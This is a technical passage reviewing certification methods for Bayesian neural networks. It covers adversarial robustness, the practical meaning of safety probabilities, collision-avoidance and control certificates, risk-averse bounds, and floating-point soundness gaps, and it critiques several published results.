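*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) extends this to data on any flat surface of lower dimension than the input space. A network that fits perfectly has zero loss everywhere on the surface, so any loss gradient there is perpendicular to the surface. The 2020 paper had proved that for any such network of infinite width there is another with the same fit and the opposite gradient, and conjectured that the two cancel in the posterior average. The 2022 proof uses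 the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average prediction has an explicit formula. In the simplest case, that average is a weighted sum of terms g(x·x′), one for each training input x′. In a direction v perpendicular to the surface, the slope of each term contains the factor v·x′, which is zero for every training input, so the slope of the average is also zero.

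The result requires infinite width, the exact posterior and, for perfect cancellation, a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge these conditions and expect some protection to remain when they hold only approximately. The theorem also covers only the average, so each sampled network may still be vulnerable. In that case, P_safe is low even though the averaged decision resists the attack. A zero gradient at x also does not bound the output elsewhere in T.

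The experiments were meant to show that the effect holds in real networks, but in *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found errors in the published code that weakened the attacks. The code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks when it should have taken the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. Large intermediate values caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. The code also applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a predicted probability of 1 into 0.23, so the attack works on a distorted loss.

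With these errors corrected, a 40-step attack on the MNIST networks reduced accuracy from the reported 97.0% to 2.19% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for VI. Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four inference methods. Under attack, the accuracy of their HMC network on MNIST fell from 99.3% to 0.6%, and that of an ordinary network with fixed weights fell to 1.1%. Those attacks allowed pixel changes of up to 0.3, but BNNs had no significant advantage under smaller changes either.

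Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem explains anything observed in finite networks, though they do not dispute the theorem itself. Their evidence is strong because they reran the original experiments and added new ones. Their result does not affect the soundness of the certificates, since a sound bound excludes every attack within T, including those nobody has tried. It does weaken the interpretation of the 2023 comparison, where Wicker and colleagues cited the 2020 paper as independent support for the view that HMC makes networks more robust.

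### Choosing a prior by its behaviour

Gaussian processes can also make the prior less arbitrary. In 2020 Wicker and colleagues rejected them for certification, arguing that a guarantee for a Gaussian-process approximation would not apply to the actual Bayesian neural network and would come without error bounds. The same objection applies to using a variational approximation in place of the exact posterior.

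Laurenti later worked on the missing error bounds with Steven Adams, Andrea Patanè and Morteza Lahijanian. Their *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) approximates a finite-width network, layer by layer, with a weighted combination of Gaussian processes, and bounds the distance between the two output distributions at a chosen finite set of inputs. Because the bound is differentiable, an optimiser can also adjust the distribution of the network's weights until the network behaves like a Gaussian process chosen by the designer. The designer can then state a prior as an expectation about functions, such as how smooth they should be, which is easier to defend than a variance of 0.5 or 2.5 for each weight.

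This addresses the gap between the outputs of a given weight distribution and a tractable model of them. It does not measure how far a variational posterior is from the exact one, and a bound at finitely many inputs does not by itself cover a continuous region T.

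## Does a certificate tell us how the model will behave in use?

A certificate is a proof about a distribution over networks, an input region T and an output set S. It shows that the system is safe in use only if T contains the inputs the system will receive and S describes what safety requires. The posterior must also reflect what is really unknown, and the program in use must compute the same functions as the networks in the analysis. The certification algorithm checks none of these assumptions, and even a perfectly tight bound would not make them more likely to hold.

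### What a P_safe of 0.98 means in use

A P_safe of 0.98 is easily mistaken for an accident rate of 2%. The number refers to networks drawn from the posterior, so its practical meaning depends on how the system uses them:

- If the system draws one network at installation and keeps it, there is a 2% chance that this network gives an unsafe output somewhere in T. It may never meet the input on which it fails.
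- If the system draws a new network for every prediction, each prediction has at most a 2% chance of being unsafe, but the risk accumulates. Over 100 predictions, the chance of at least one unsafe output can reach 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.
- If the system averages the networks, even 0.98 does not guarantee the decision. The other 2% can tip the average if the safe networks favour the right class only narrowly.

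An unsafe output is also not yet an accident, which depends on the rest of the system and on what happens around it.

### Covering every encounter

Most experiments certify small regions around test inputs and leave the space between them unexamined. Wicker and colleagues' 2023 study of aircraft collision avoidance is an exception. Its 40 BNNs advise an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or report no conflict. Wicker and colleagues divided the whole input space into 1.8 million cells, matched to the spacing of the labelled examples, and required the networks to give the labelled advisory throughout each cell. They counted a cell as safe if P_safe was provably above 0.98 and unsafe if provably below 0.05.

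| Labelled advisory | Certified safe | Certified unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 74.0% | 20.6% | 5.9% |
| Strong left | 53.4% | 34.0% | 12.5% |
| Strong right | 55.0% | 37.0% | 7.9% |

The published shares for all five advisories add up to 100.5%, because the strong-left results outnumber the stated total of strong-left cells. The printed box widths also cannot account for these percentages, which is a more serious reason for doubt.

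If the figures are right, the survey adds a good deal to the accuracy score of 92%, which does not show that the system is weakest on strong turns. Wicker and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shortage of training examples for those turns, which a developer could correct. They also conclude that about 18% of the decisions were correct but not robust. That figure is 92% minus 74%, so it counts the undecided cells as not robust. If the accuracy refers to the same cells, the results prove that the decision was correct but not robust in only about 13% of them, the 20.6% certified unsafe less the 8% that were wrong.

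Some of the unsafe cells may also be a product of the grid. Where the correct advisory changes from weak left to strong left, the network will give the "wrong" answer in part of some cell unless its boundary between the two runs exactly along the cell walls. Smaller cells would reduce the share of cells that the boundary crosses. All errors also count the same under S, whether the network advises a weak left turn instead of a strong one or a turn towards the other aircraft.

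Full coverage of single encounters also does not cover a whole flight. If an aircraft passes through 50 cells, each with a P_safe of 0.98, a different 2% of the networks could fail in each cell. The guaranteed share of networks that are safe in all 50 is therefore 1 − 50 × 0.02 = 0. The full coverage also applies only to P_safe. For the averaged decision, Wicker and colleagues used larger regions and left gaps between them to save computation.

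In a cell certified as safe, therefore, nearly all the networks agree with the label. Whether the aircraft then miss each other depends on how good the labels are, how the pilot responds, how accurate the instruments are and whether a third aircraft is present.

### Images and unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can divide the space of all photographs into cells, so for images T is a small neighbourhood of one picture. Even training for robustness in such small neighbourhoods can greatly reduce accuracy. The 2023 traffic-sign network was about 72% accurate after robust training. Wicker and colleagues attribute the problem to robust Bayesian training, which cannot yet handle images this large and complex.

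Wicker and colleagues' 2024 network was more accurate, at 96% on three classes of sign, but they obtained useful robustness guarantees only for pixel changes up to 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary 8-bit camera records brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee for one image covers no other image the camera could have recorded. It does cover tiny changes introduced later, for example when software resizes the image. Dirt on the lens or fading light would change the pixels far more.

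Certificates of uncertainty are meant to help with inputs unlike the training data. They show that no class receives a high average probability anywhere in T, so the system could hand the case to a person. In 2023 Wicker and colleagues certified this for 398 of 400 images of random noise, and for 17 of 20 nonsense or foreign traffic signs. The chest X-ray study, where such certificates failed at the highest resolution, used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing as its unfamiliar images. A hospital is more likely to encounter an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine, which is probably harder to tell from the training data than those images are.

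In the X-ray study, Wicker and colleagues count a prediction as uncertain if its highest class probability is below 0.8. They call this threshold arbitrary and say that it may need calibration. By this definition, a network that puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.79 is uncertain, but a doctor might well act on that figure.

### Certifying a sequence of steps

Many systems make decisions whose effects carry over into the next decision. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, extend certification to this case. Here the BNN is a learned model of how a system moves:

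x_k = f_w(x_{k−1}, u_{k−1}) + v_k,

where x is the state, u the action chosen by a control policy, and v random noise. The aim is to bound from below the probability that the system reaches a goal region within a fixed number of steps without first entering an unsafe one.

The algorithm divides the states into cells and works backwards from the last step. Cells in the goal have the value 1, and unsafe cells have the value 0. For any other cell q, the simplest version computes

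K_k(q) = v · ηⁿ · P(H).

The threshold v (a number, unlike the noise) is a value already guaranteed for nearby cells from the next step onwards. H is a set of weight boxes for which every state in q provably moves to a cell with a value of at least v. The algorithm finds these boxes the same way the 2020 method does. The factor ηⁿ is the probability that the noise in all n dimensions stays within the range considered. With η = 0.99 and four dimensions, it is 0.961. If H holds 95% of the posterior, the guaranteed value is 0.95 × 0.961 ≈ 0.91 for a cell one step from the goal and about 0.83 for a cell two steps away.

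The experiments used a simulated point mass that has to steer around obstacles, with two dimensions for position and two for velocity. For policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, the average guaranteed probability was about 0.2 in all three obstacle layouts. Using the same backward calculation to choose the action with the best bound at each step raised the averages to between 0.60 and 0.79. In the hardest layout, the share of states with a bound above zero rose from 19% to 91%. The resulting policies also succeeded in 94% to 100% of simulated runs, compared with about 80% for the original policies.

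In the first layout, the average bound over all states was 0.789, which is surprisingly high given that 80.8% of states had a bound above zero. The average over those states is therefore 0.976. Under the printed formula, no state outside the goal can exceed 0.961, so about 40% of the certified states would have to lie in the goal itself. Either the goal states contribute heavily to the average, or the calculation did not follow the printed formula.

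The guarantee covers the learned model, not the physical system, and Wicker and colleagues state that their results hold for a specific BNN posterior. Extending the guarantee to the physical system would require a bound on the model's error. If the true probabilities of moving from state to state differ from the model's by at most δ for any set of next states, the success probability over N steps can be up to Nδ lower. With 50 steps and an error of 0.01, the guaranteed success probability falls by 0.5.

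With the ordinary policy in the first layout, variational inference gave an average bound 1.88 times as high as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to variational inference's tendency to understate uncertainty, so overconfidence can improve a controller's certificate too.

The model also draws new weights at every time step. A real vehicle has one mass and one coefficient of friction, so an error about them persists. Suppose 10% of the posterior represents a slippery surface, and the vehicle crashes only after three slippery steps in a row. If the surface stays the same, the crash probability is 10%, but with new weights at each of three steps it is 0.1%. If a single slippery step causes a crash, resampling overstates the crash probability, giving 65% over ten steps instead of 10%.

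### Unlimited time

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) consider the opposite case, where the BNN is the controller. They train a second, ordinary network to certify that the system stays safe indefinitely. Such certificates typically describe a set of safe states that the system cannot leave once inside. Lechner and colleagues compute a set of weights for which the guarantee holds, then restrict the posterior to that set by rejecting any weights sampled outside it.

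Rejecting networks outside the certified set deals with the remaining 2% in a P_safe of 0.98, because the system never uses them. In their 2024 paper on adversarial robustness, Wicker and colleagues object that the approach does not support Gaussian posteriors, whose weights have no upper or lower limit. Rejecting the tails answers the practical part of this objection, but the controller's weights then no longer follow the Gaussian that training produced.

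The method requires a known system without noise, as Wicker and colleagues point out in the reach-avoid paper. Noise makes a guarantee over unlimited time much harder. If every step carries a failure probability of at least 0.0001, the chance of failure after 10,000 steps is at least 63%, and it approaches 100% as the steps continue. In slides about this work, Lechner (2022) leaves the combination of a random controller and a random system to future work. The two approaches therefore complement each other, but neither covers a BNN controller in a noisy system that the designer knows only from data.

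### Bad cases and unknown distributions

Another way to get closer to actual use is to measure how bad the worst cases are. In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) bound the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For classification, they score each outcome by the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the right one, so a negative score means a correct answer.

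On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average score under pixel noise was −0.19, which looks robust. But the average was 0.44 over the worst half of outcomes and 0.89 over the worst quarter, each to within 0.1. So in the worst quarter the network was usually confident and wrong, which a bound on the overall average would not have revealed.

Zhang and colleagues obtain these figures by sampling both inputs and weights, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It also needs a distribution over the inputs, which P_safe does not. An adversarial input that random noise almost never produces has almost no effect on the result. Their bounds on MNIST were much tighter than those of BNN-DP, but the two guarantees are not equivalent because BNN-DP covers every input in T. The sampled figure may be more useful for systems likely to face ordinary disturbances,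 but could be misleading for systems that face a deliberate attacker.

The input distribution in use is rarely known exactly, and neither is the noise in a control system. Laurenti's later work on control addresses this distributional uncertainty by requiring a guarantee to hold for a whole set of distributions. A common choice is every distribution within some Wasserstein distance r of a reference distribution. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

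For example, suppose the reference distribution for a vehicle's sideways drift never exceeds 0.1 metres, and a barrier stands at 1.1 metres. Any probability would have to move at least 1 metre to reach the barrier. If r is 0.02 metres, at most 2% of the probability can move that far, so the chance of hitting the barrier is at most 2%, whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

But the true distribution has to be in the set. If the designer estimates the reference from data, the usual results require enough independent samples from the distribution that will apply in use. In the result that Zhang and colleagues use, one part of the error shrinks only as N^(−1/n) for N samples in n dimensions, so with four dimensions, halving that part takes 16 times as much data. No amount of old data shows how far the distribution will move when the tyres wear out or the weather changes, so the designer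 has to choose r by judgement to allow for that change, and a larger r gives a weaker guarantee.

### The program that runs

Proofs about neural networks normally treat the weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round. In double precision, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order of additions from run to run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct bound on the real-valued output may therefore fail to enclose the deployed program's output.

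They also showed how an attacker could exploit this. They gave an MNIST network extra neurons that compute sums like the one above, and so detect the precision or order of the arithmetic. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Every verifier they tested missed some of these hidden behaviours.

The danger is much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained networks running in 32-bit arithmetic and found them only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray found none for test images at the standard sizes, such as 0.3 for MNIST. Murray then added very large biases that cancel out in exact arithmetic.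 Accuracy hardly changed, but Murray found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified MNIST images at the standard size.

With 16-bit arithmetic, however, the normally trained networks had false certificates for input changes as small as about 0.0004. That is smaller than the 0.001 per pixel used in several BNN experiments, although Murray found the false certificates at inputs chosen to lie close to a decision boundary.

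Both studies concern ordinary networks, but the argument also applies to BNNs. With an HMC posterior, each weight box is a single ordinary network, and the certificate relies on the same bound propagation. With VI, a box contains a continuum of such networks, and the certifier must also compute the box's probability. Multiplying 100,000 factors in 32-bit arithmetic can introduce a relative error of up to about 0.6%, which matters when the safety threshold is 0.98. Double precision makes this error negligible.

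Rounding in the deployed network is harder to account for. Szász and colleagues show that IBP is sound for the deployed program if the program always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier exactly matches that order, the precision and the rounding rules. Murray instead bounds the largest possible rounding error separately and requires that much extra margin before issuing a certificate. For a BNN, that bound would have to hold for every network in a weight box, and the extra margin would somewhat loosen bounds that are already loose.
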